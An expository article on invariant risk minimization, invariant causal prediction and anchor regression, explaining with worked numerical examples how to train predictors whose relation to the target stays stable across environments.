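# Invariant risk minimization and learning predictors that stay stable across environments

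## Environments, spurious correlations and what a stable predictor is

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training predictive models on data from several sources so that they rely only on relations between input and target that hold in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for cases where a model will be used on data unlike its training data. Statisticians had built tests for stable relations a few years earlier. Researchers have since proposed compromises and rival penalties, and have criticized the method extensively.

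The usual way to train a predictor is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training data and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual value, for example as the squared difference between them. ERM works well when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they come from a different distribution ("out-of-distribution" cases), a low average training loss guarantees little, because a predictor can achieve it by relying on relations that merely happened to hold in the sample as well as on ones that will last.

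A standard example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most cows in the training set stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Adding a few beach cows to the training set may not fix this. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a version with such exceptions, in which the network keeps its color rule and memorizes the exceptions. The green background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

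Comparing photographs from different places might reveal which features are spuriously correlated with the label, which a single set of photographs cannot do. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which indicates that it is spurious. Each country is an environment, meaning a setting with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. A hospital, a year or an experimental condition can also be an environment. Standard practice discards the differences between environments. For example, the makers of MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this erased information about which correlations were stable across writers.

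In symbols, the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. ERM minimizes the average of $R^e$ over the training environments. The methods in this family aim at something harder, a low value of

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains the training environments and also many that nobody has observed. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, sets the same goal and gives the example of data from ten countries and a predictor meant for all the others. Put so baldly, the task is hopeless, since an unseen environment could be anything. One has to assume something that ties the environments together, and the usual assumption is causal.

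### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. In the usual version the noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable is its own cause through any chain of others. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1).$$

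The second number in each bracket is a variance. For example, let $X_1$ be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, $Y$ the severity of the resulting disease and $X_2$ the reading of a test that responds to the disease. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two training environments, say two hospitals, have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment. A third hospital may have patients with a different spread of exposures, which replaces the equation for $X_1$. Its test device may be stuck at zero, which replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow 0$.

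The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same under an intervention on any variable other than $Y$. Suppose $Y \leftarrow f_Y(\text{causes}, N_Y)$, where the noise $N_Y$ is independent of the causes. When the causes equal $x$, $Y$ has the distribution of $f_Y(x, N_Y)$, which for a given $x$ depends only on the function $f_Y$ and the distribution of $N_Y$. An intervention on another variable changes neither. It may change how often the causes equal $x$, but not the distribution of $Y$ when they do. Bühlmann states this as a proposition and notes that the proof is trivial.

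The same argument fails for an effect of $Y$. Inferring the disease from the test reading requires knowing how the disease produces readings and how common each degree of disease is. How common each degree is depends on the equations for $X_1$ and $Y$, so if the exposures change, the inference changes too, even though the test works exactly as before.

The proposition assumes that the environment does not act on $Y$ directly or alter the mechanism that produces it. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the causes and $Y$, because such a variable would make the noise depend on the causes. Arjovsky and colleagues relax one of these conditions by letting the noise variance of $Y$ change within a finite range, as it does in their example, as long as the mean of $Y$ given its causes stays the same. The proposition establishes that the direct causes give a stable relation, but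 other sets of variables may do so as well.

### The example in numbers

A least-squares regression on one variable has the weight covariance over variance. Here $X_1$ has variance $s$ and covariance $s$ with $Y$, so the regression on $X_1$ alone has weight $s/s = 1$. The test reading $X_2$ has variance $2s + 1$ and covariance $2s$ with $Y$, which gives the weight $2s/(2s+1)$. For the regression on both, the two weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ must satisfy

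$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad s\,a_1 + (2s+1)\,a_2 = 2s,$$

and the solution is $a_1 = 1/(s+1)$ and $a_2 = s/(s+1)$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone is free of $s$. (The rule that ignores both inputs and always predicts zero is stable too, and useless.)

| Regression | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $X_1$ alone: weight on $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On $X_2$ alone: weight on $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.167 |
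| On both: weight on $X_1$ | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.909 |
| On both: weight on $X_2$ | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.091 |

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two hospitals gives the same weights as a single environment with $s = 15$, namely 1/16 (about 0.06) on $X_1$ and 15/16 (about 0.94) on $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is larger because, in training, the test differs from the disease with variance 1, while the exposure differs from it with variance 10 or 20. Weighting the hospitals differently hardly matters, since every mixture puts between 0.909 and 0.952 on $X_2$. Minimizing the larger of the two training risks does not help either, because it gives the same fit as $s = 20$.

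The expected squared error of the pooled fit is $(s + 225)/256$, which gives 0.92 in the first hospital and 0.96 in the second. The causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ always has an error of $s$, so its errors there are 10 and 20. Anyone choosing between the two by training error would therefore reject the causal rule. But in a hospital with $s = 0.1$, the pooled fit still has an error of 0.88, while the causal rule's error is only 0.10, close to the 0.09 of the best linear rule for that hospital.

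The causal rule has lower risk than the pooled fit only when $s$ is below 15/17, or about 0.88. Above that, the pooled fit has lower risk, by a factor that approaches 256 as $s$ grows. If only $s$ changes and it can reach 20, the pooled fit therefore has a much lower worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust training gives predictors that work well within the range of noise seen in training, while the invariant rule works well for all noise levels. Their example does not support this claim when only $s$ changes.

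Interventions on $X_2$ reverse the comparison. With the test stuck at zero, the pooled fit has an error of about $1.88\,s$, nearly twice that of the causal rule. If $X_2$ is set to a million, as Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, the error is around 900 billion. Any rule with a nonzero weight on $X_2$ has unbounded error over interventions of this sort. Among rules that ignore $X_2$, arbitrary interventions on $X_1$ produce unbounded error unless the weight on $X_1$ is 1. Only $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a finite worst-case error. Bühlmann gives the general version for linear models, in which the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case squared error over all environments that leave the equation for $Y$ intact. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the environments where the predictor is used include shifts this extreme.

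### Autonomy and invariance before machine learning

Economists recognized this problem by the 1940s. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, asked why simple relations that fit one stretch of economic data so often fail on the next, and used a car as an example. On a flat, dry road, one can measure how the car's top speed depends on the throttle, and the resulting rule is good enough to drive by. But a change in any working part may upset that rule, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold for one part when the others change. Haavelmo called relations that survive such changes "autonomous", a term borrowed from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch. Relations derived by combining several others are "confluent", and usually less autonomous than the relations they combine. The regression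 of $Y$ on both $X_1$ and $X_2$ is an example, because its weights depend on both the equation for $Y$ and the equation for $X_2$, and a change in either one shifts them.

Haavelmo also considered what happens when one equation in a system is replaced while the rest still hold, which is essentially the modern definition of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the word "autonomous" in today's causal models to this econometric usage. It also shows why such models need interventions. In the system $Y = aX + U$ and $Z = bX + cY + V$, substituting the first equation into the second gives a new equation in which $Z$ depends only on $X$ and a new error term. The original and rewritten systems imply the same correlations among $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. They differ only in what they imply would happen to $Z$ if someone intervened on $Y$.

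In the passages of *Making Things Happen* (2003) that Lopez-Paz quotes, the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. He adds that calling a relation invariant is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which it holds. For instance, with the numbers above, we can't say whether the causal rule or the pooled fit is the safer choice until we specify which changes to guard against.

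### Four things that can stay constant

"Invariance" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they lead to very different predictors in the example. $\Phi$ denotes the representation, the function that turns an input into the features the final predictor $w$ acts on.

One can ask that the distribution of the features $\Phi(X^e)$ be the same in every environment. Much work on domain adaptation, which fits a model from one source of data to another, does so. In the example this leaves nothing to work with, because every weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a variance that grows with $s$. The demand can also do damage when the share of each label changes. Suppose half the cases are positive in one environment and nine tenths in another. A classifier that is perfect in the first calls half the cases positive, and with matched features it must call half of them positive in the second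 as well, so it gets at least 40% wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this case, put the best possible accuracy at 20%. It is 60%, but their point stands.)

Matching the distribution of the features given the target, $P(\Phi(X^e) \mid Y^e)$, is a natural repair to try, but it selects the wrong variable in the example. Given $Y$, the test reading $X_2$ has mean $Y$ and variance 1 in both hospitals, while the exposure $X_1$ has variance $s/2$, which differs between them. The method therefore keeps $X_2$ and drops $X_1$. When the distribution of the target is the same in every environment, Bayes' rule guarantees that features matched in this way are also stable predictors. That guarantee does not apply here because the spread of $Y$ differs between the hospitals.

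IRM and invariant causal prediction, which uses statistical tests for stability, instead require the target given the features to be stable. Among single features that predict $Y$ at all, this criterion selects $X_1$. Its weaker form requires the same conditional mean in every environment, and its stronger form requires the same conditional distribution. The mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is always $X_1$, which is enough for a single predictor to be optimal in every environment under squared error. But the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $s$, which changes between environments, so a test that requires equal distributions would reject even the true cause. If the full set of inputs already meets the criterion, the environments differ only by covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the relation of target to input unchanged, and there is no spurious feature to remove.

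Finally, one can require equal risk in both hospitals. The causal rule fails this test badly, with errors of 10 and 20, because the noise in $Y$ makes one hospital harder to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to spurious features. The only linear rule with the same error in both hospitals is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which has an error of exactly 1 at every $s$ but gives no protection against a broken medical test. This result also depends on the medical test working identically in the two training hospitals. If its noise had differed between them, neither equal risk nor matching given the target would have selected $X_2$.

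Researchers have reached five different conclusions about how to train a stable predictor. Invariant causal prediction tests sets of variables for a stable relation to the target and keeps only the variables common to every set that passes, so it seldom selects a variable that isn't a cause. Anchor regression and stabilized regression trade some stability for accuracy, on the assumption that extreme shifts are rare in practice. IRM learns a representation, so it can be used on images, where no single pixel is a plausible cause of the target. Risk extrapolation (REx) and related methods penalize differences in risk or gradient between environments, in the hope that a predictor that does equally well across the training environments will also do well in new ones. Defenders of empirical risk minimization (ERM) reply that a flexible model trained on pooled data from enough different environments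 may already be about as stable as one trained with these specialized methods.

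## Testing which predictors are stable: invariant causal prediction

Data can refute the claim that a set of variables predicts the target in the same way in every environment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a procedure that tests such claims and has a bound on how often it errs. As long as no environment acts on the target itself, a set of variables whose relation to the target changes between environments can't be the full set of direct causes, so ICP discards it. The user doesn't need to know the causal graph or which variables the environments disturbed. When the data can't settle what the causes are, ICP returns a short list or an empty one. This is useful when a false lead would waste a lot of work, as when a biologist is choosing the next gene to delete.

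### The procedure and its guarantee

In the linear version, Peters and colleagues assume that some set $S^*$ of inputs satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k^e + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment, where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the inputs in $S^*$ and always has the same distribution. The inputs themselves may vary in any way. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set, barring interventions on $Y$ and hidden common causes. The procedure has three steps:

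1. For each subset $S$ of the inputs, including the empty one, regress $Y$ on $S$ and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals agree across environments.
2. Keep $S$ unless the test rejects agreement at level $\alpha$, for example 5%.
3. Report the intersection of the subsets kept, written $\hat{S}$. If none remains, report the empty set.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the first step. The first fits the regression on all but one environment, predicts the outcomes in the environment left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than a shared model would produce. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals in each environment with those in the other environments.

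ICP guarantees that $P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$. The probability that $\hat{S}$ includes any variable that isn't a cause is therefore at most $\alpha$. This holds because $\hat{S}$ is the intersection of the subsets that pass the test, so it contains only members of $S^*$ whenever $S^*$ passes. Since $S^*$ is stable, a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Errors on other subsets don't affect this bound. Wrongly keeping an unstable subset can only remove variables from $\hat{S}$, and if $S^*$ passes, wrongly rejecting another stable subset can only add members of $S^*$. This means ICP can run thousands of tests without lowering $\alpha$ to correct for their number.

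The method also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each subset kept, it computes the usual $1-\alpha$ intervals from the pooled data, setting the coefficient of every variable outside the subset to zero, and then takes the union over subsets. The result covers the true coefficients with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, because it can miss them only if the test rejects $S^*$ or the interval for $S^*$ misses, and each of these has probability at most $\alpha$.

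### A case with two inputs

We return to the two hospitals, with exposure $X_1$, disease $Y$ and test reading $X_2$, but now the noise in the disease has variance 1 in both. The hospitals differ only in the variance of exposure, which is $s = 10$ in one and $s = 20$ in the other. The two predictors give four subsets to test.

| Subset | Weights, $s=10$ | Weights, $s=20$ | Residual variance | Stable? |
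|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 and 21 | No |
| $\{X_1\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| $\{X_2\}$ | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.917 and 0.955 | No |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

The subsets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ pass, and their intersection is $\{X_1\}$, the true cause. The pair passes because both hospitals use the same medical test, so the reading adds the same information about the disease in each. The pair also has half the prediction error of the cause alone, so stabilized regression would keep it. ICP drops the reading because these data do not rule out the exposure alone as the stable set.

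Small samples make the answer less informative but not wrong. With a few hundred patients per hospital, the test often misses the difference between 0.917 and 0.955. It then keeps $\{X_2\}$ as well, and the intersection is empty. The answer is also empty if the hospitals differ only in their test devices, because the distribution of $Y$ is then the same in both and the subset with no inputs passes, which makes the intersection empty.

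Peters and colleagues give conditions under which ICP finds every cause in a linear model with Gaussian noise, given unlimited data. One sufficient condition is that each input has its own environment where only that input is changed, either by setting it to a value other than its usual mean or by changing the variance of its noise. A single extra environment also suffices if it randomly rescales the noise of all the inputs at once. For almost all values of the coefficients, intervening on just one cause of $Y$ is enough if every other cause of $Y$ also acts directly on that cause. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify, while merging them can shrink it.

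Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings where the true causes were known. ICP kept its rate of false selections to the intended 5%, while every alternative reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise.

### Genes and college degrees

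The most direct test on real data used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To predict whether gene A affects gene B, they left out the third of the strains that included the deletion of A, then used that deletion to check the prediction. A prediction counted as correct if deleting A pushed the activity of B into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. To limit the search, they first picked ten candidate causes per gene with an ordinary regression method and tested subsets of at most three.

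ICP reported eight pairs at a strict significance level, and six were correct. Random guessing is right 9.2% of the time. Four alternative methods, each allowed its eight strongest pairs, got one or two right. These numbers are small and depend on the settings. Peters and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least one subset fit the data well. With a looser requirement, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, still far above chance. The check also doesn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, since deleting either would change the activity of B.

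In their other application, they look for what leads American teenagers to complete a bachelor's degree. The data cover 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 high schools, with 13 attributes such as test scores, family income and the parents' education. They created the environments by splitting this observational data into pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, the median distance, and pupils who lived farther away. Such a split is valid if the splitting variable is not an effect of the target and affects it only through the measured inputs. Of the $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero, those for a higher test score, which raised the chance of a degree, and for having a father without a college degree, which lowered it. Nobody can check this result against an experiment, and the assumption that distance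 acts only through the measured inputs is doubtful, because living near a college makes attending cheaper.

### Nonlinear relations

If the true relations are curved, the guarantee can fail when the test is linear. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example in which the target is $Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \eta_Y$. The second input is an effect of the target and of the first input, $X_2 = Y - X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \eta_2$, and the two noise terms have equal variance. Substituting one equation into the other shows that $Y - X_1 - 0.5X_2$ equals $(\eta_Y - \eta_2)/2$, whatever the distribution of $X_1$. The linear regression on both inputs is therefore stable, and no other linear regression is, so linear ICP reports both inputs as causes even though $X_2$ is an effect.

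The nonlinear version replaces the comparison of coefficients with a more general hypothesis,

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S,$$

where $E$ is the label of the environment. It states that once the variables in $S$ are known, learning which environment a case came from gives no further information about $Y$. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and the environment can now be a continuous quantity such as time. The difficulty lies in the test itself. No useful test of conditional independence controls its error rate without further assumptions, so the guarantee is only as good as the assumptions of the test chosen. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches in simulations. The most dependable fitted one nonlinear model to the pooled data and compared the distributions of its residuals between environments. All six kept false selections near or below 5%, but they found few causes. On a scale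 where 1 means exact recovery, the average score was at most about a third for a target with one cause and a tenth for a target with three.

Invariant causal prediction has also been applied to national fertility rates, with nine possible causes and the continent as the environment. Three subsets of the possible causes passed the invariance test. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality and various economic variables. Infant and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can replace the other, so the three subsets have no variable in common.

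Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore look for "defining sets", the smallest groups of variables that share at least one member with every subset that passed. The two mortality rates form one such set. With the usual probability of $1-\alpha$, at least one of them is a cause of fertility, though we can't tell from the data which. As a further check, they left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. ICP's 80% prediction intervals covered 88% of the true changes, compared with 61% for a random forest that used all nine variables. ICP's coverage is higher partly because its intervals are wider, since they combine the intervals from all the models that passed.

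### Environments that act on the target, and hidden causes

The guarantee requires that $S^*$ be stable. If an environment changes how $Y$ arises, or if a hidden variable influences both $Y$ and one of its causes, even the true causes may fail the test. Peters and colleagues argue that the harm is usually limited. Often every subset fails, and ICP returns nothing. If some subset passes, ICP still returns only direct or indirect causes of $Y$, given unlimited data and no coincidental cancellations between causal effects.

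This reassurance can fail with limited data. In the original version of the two-hospital example, the variance of the noise in the disease also doubled from one hospital to the other, so all four subsets are unstable and ICP should report nothing. Suppose each hospital has 200 patients. A statistical test will almost always detect the doubled residual variance of the causal rule, and will detect the change in the variance of $Y$ as easily. But the weights in the regression on $X_2$ and in the regression on both inputs change by less than 0.05, and the test will usually miss both changes. ICP then keeps $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, and wrongly reports the test reading $X_2$, which is in both subsets, as a cause of the disease.

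There are partial remedies. If only a few environments act on the target, one can keep any subset of inputs that is stable after dropping that many environments, without knowing which ones do. For hidden common causes, Peters and colleagues weaken the hypothesis. They still require $Y - X\gamma$ to have the same distribution in every environment, but not to be independent of the inputs. The guarantee still holds if the environment affects neither the hidden variables nor the noise. But ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients, so one has to search a grid of possible values, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

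### From tests to a single objective

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, set out to avoid the empty answers. Their estimator minimizes

$$\sum_e R^e(\beta) + \lambda \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0} \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)\,X_j^e\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $R^e$ is the squared error in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when the residuals are uncorrelated with every variable in use, in every environment. This means that no environment would prefer other coefficients on those variables. The empty set also has zero penalty, but its prediction error is high, so the first term favors larger stable sets.

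One of their examples shows the gain over ICP. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces $X_2 \leftarrow c^e Y + \text{noise}$, where only the sensitivity $c^e$ differs between two environments. ICP returns the empty set because the distribution of $Y$ never changes. The new estimator recovers $X_1$ once $\lambda$ is large enough, provided that the two sensitivities differ and their product is not 1. If the sensitivities are 2 and 0.5, for example, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.4 in both environments. The rule based on $X_2$ also has the same average error as the causal rule, so the objective can't separate them. A test on residual variance could, since the residual variance of the $X_2$ rule is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other.

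Requiring only a stable mean helps when the noise in the target varies. In the original hospitals, the causal rule has zero penalty despite its unequal errors. But $\lambda$ must exceed about 158 before that rule beats every rule that uses the test reading, because the reading is highly predictive and its weight barely changes between hospitals. Fan and colleagues prove that a sufficient value of $\lambda$ depends on the ratio of the spurious relation's strength to its variation between environments. A user doesn't know this ratio, and setting $\lambda$ very high can make the estimator drop true causes. In one simulated sample of 300 observations per environment, an extreme value led it to keep only one of three causes.

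In the same simulation, which had 12 inputs, the new method did better at a moderate value. With 200 observations per environment, its squared error in the coefficients was about 0.1, while the error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 regardless of the amount of data. ICP failed to select the causes even with 1,000 observations per environment. However, the new method lacks ICP's error bound at a level fixed in advance.

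Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the idea to neural networks. One network predicts $Y$ from a selection of the inputs. For each environment a second network, which sees only the same inputs, tries to predict the first one's errors. If it succeeds anywhere, the first network pays a penalty. With a perfect opponent the penalty is proportional to

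$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(X^e) - \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X_S^e]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $S$ the set of inputs it uses. It vanishes only if $g$ is the best predictor from those inputs in every environment. Two environments can be enough to recover the stable set. When the interventions are too few to reveal the direct causes, the method finds a substitute set that Gu and colleagues call "pragmatic direct causes". A smooth approximation to the choice of inputs makes training by gradient steps possible, though the statistical theory describes the true optimum, which such training may not reach.

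### The cost of the search

ICP may have to test $2^p$ subsets of $p$ inputs, or about $10^{15}$ when $p = 50$. It can stop early if the empty set passes or if two passing subsets share no inputs, but it then returns the empty set. Limiting the size of the subsets or screening the inputs first reduces the number of tests, though screening requires the assumption that it removes no causes. Fan and colleagues also search exhaustively for the minimum of their objective.

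A faster method that always works probably doesn't exist. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider a simplified problem with two environments, linear regression and exactly known covariances, so there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether any nonempty set of inputs has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. They prove that this is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into it. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in $p$ unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the stable set.

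Finding an approximate answer is no easier in the worst case. By contrast, fast methods for choosing a few relevant variables in ordinary regression predict well under mild conditions. The result does not rule out methods that exploit special structure, and the same paper proposes one. It adds a penalty on the size of each coefficient to pooled least squares, with a larger weight for inputs whose inclusion makes predictions vary more between environments. A user can limit how many combinations go into computing those weights. If the causal structure is simple enough, a small limit suffices to recover the causal coefficients, and lower penalties give compromises between the causal coefficients and the pooled fit.

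Bayesian versions give a probability instead of a pass or fail. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) uses a regression in which each environment has its own coefficients, drawn from a distribution around shared global ones. An input counts as invariant if its local and global coefficients are close and differ from zero. This avoids testing every subset separately, but the result depends on how close the coefficients must be. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) compute a probability for each candidate set of invariant inputs. Under the assumptions of Peters and colleagues, they prove that the probability concentrates on the true set as data accumulate, and does so faster when the environments differ more. An approximate version handles many inputs, and both versions were more accurate than existing methods in their simulations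 and on real data. When two inputs are nearly interchangeable, such as the two child mortality rates, this kind of model can divide the probability between them, whereas ICP's intersection would drop both.

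## Trading accuracy against stability: anchor regression and stabilized regression

A rule that is stable under every possible shift can be much less accurate under the shifts that actually happen, as the causal rule was in the original two-hospital example. That loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the medical test could stop working at the next hospital, but not if the next hospital will only be a somewhat more extreme version of the first two. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. Their method protects against shifts up to a size the user chooses.

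Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) propose stabilized regression in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. Unlike ICP, the method keeps variables that improve a stable prediction even if they may not be causes.

### The anchor regression loss

An anchor is a variable that influences the other variables but that none of them influences, such as the hospital a patient came from, the date or the experimental batch. Only the training data need to include it. Write $A$ for the anchor, $r = Y - \beta^\top X$ for the residual of a linear predictor, and $P_A r$ for the best linear prediction of that residual from the anchor. With all variables centered at zero, anchor regression minimizes

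$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the environment label, $P_A r$ is the average residual in that environment. The second term is then large when a model predicts too low in one hospital and too high in another. The two expectations sum to the ordinary squared error, so the loss is the pooled risk plus a penalty on $\mathbb{E}[(P_A r)^2]$ with weight $\lambda = \gamma - 1$.

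Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable $H$ that affects both the input and the target:

$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The two values of $A$ could represent two hospitals whose patients differ in average exposure, and the hidden variable $H$ could be smoking. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, and the coefficient that minimizes the loss is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$.

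At $\gamma = 0$ the coefficient is 2, the slope within each hospital. At $\gamma = 1$ the method is ordinary least squares, or ERM, and the coefficient is 1.67. As $\gamma \to \infty$ the coefficient approaches 1, the instrumental variables estimate. An instrument is a variable that affects $Y$ only through $X$ and is unrelated to the hidden causes, so dividing its effect on $Y$ by its effect on $X$ gives the causal effect of $X$. In the example, moving from one hospital to the other raises the averages of both $X$ and $Y$ by 2, so the ratio is 1.

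Suppose that a new hospital shifts everyone's exposure by $t$. The expected squared errors are then:

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient | $t=0$ | $t=1$ (as in training) | $t=2.24$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| $\infty$ (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

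Setting $\gamma = 5$ raises the training error by 12% over least squares and more than halves the error at $t = 5$. The causal coefficient has the lower error only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, more than three times the shifts in training.

### What the method guarantees

The value 2.24 in the table is $\sqrt{5}$, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case error over shifts up to that size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the inputs, the target and any hidden variables follow linear structural equations, that the anchor enters these equations additively, and that it is independent of the noise. A future environment may add a shift $v$ to the equations but must leave the coefficients and the noise distribution unchanged. For every $\beta$, the anchor regression loss then equals

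$$\sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big],$$

where $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts whose square, in every direction, is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared shift that the anchor caused in training. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes the worst-case error over $C^\gamma$.

The proof uses the linearity of the equations, which makes the residual a weighted sum of the noise terms and the shift. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the expected squared residual is a noise part plus a shift part. In training, the shift comes from the anchor, so the noise part is the first term of the loss and the anchor's average contribution is the second. The largest contribution of any shift in $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma$ times that average.

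Unlike ICP and instrumental variables, this theorem allows the anchor to act directly on the target or on hidden variables. The coefficients then lose their causal meaning, and Bühlmann calls what such methods provide a "diluted form of causality". Causal coefficients may not be desirable in this case. If the anchor in the example acts on $H$ instead of $X$, the anchor regression coefficient moves from 2 toward 3 as $\gamma$ grows, away from the causal value of 1. Under a shift of $t$ in $H$, the causal rule has an error of $5 + 4t^2$, which is higher at every $t$ than the least squares error of about $3.22 + 0.44t^2$.

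Anchor regression's guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. Adding anchors extends the guarantee to more directions, but an anchor for a kind of shift that never recurs reduces accuracy in exchange for stability the predictor doesn't need.

### Computing it

Anchor regression needs no special software. When the environments are labeled, it can be run as least squares on transformed data. The transformation multiplies the distance between each environment's average and the overall average by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, while keeping each case in the same position relative to its own environment's average.

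Suppose the first hospital has two patients with $(X, Y)$ equal to $(0, -1)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the second has two with $(-2, -3)$ and $(0, 1)$. The slope is 2 within each hospital and 1 between the hospital averages, which are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Least squares on all four patients gives a slope of $12/8 = 1.5$. Setting $\gamma = 4$ doubles the averages, which doubles the difference between the hospitals but leaves the differences within each one unchanged. The data become $(1, 0)$, $(3, 4)$, $(-3, -4)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and least squares now gives $24/20 = 1.2$.

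### Shifts in the noise

Anchor regression with environment labels responds only to differences in averages. In the earlier two-hospital examples every variable has mean zero in both hospitals, so the penalty is zero for every linear rule and anchor regression gives the least-squares fit whatever the value of $\gamma$. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the approach to environments that change the variance of the noise as well. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimizes

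$$\min_e R^e(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e \Big(R^e(\beta) - \min_{e'} R^{e'}(\beta)\Big),$$

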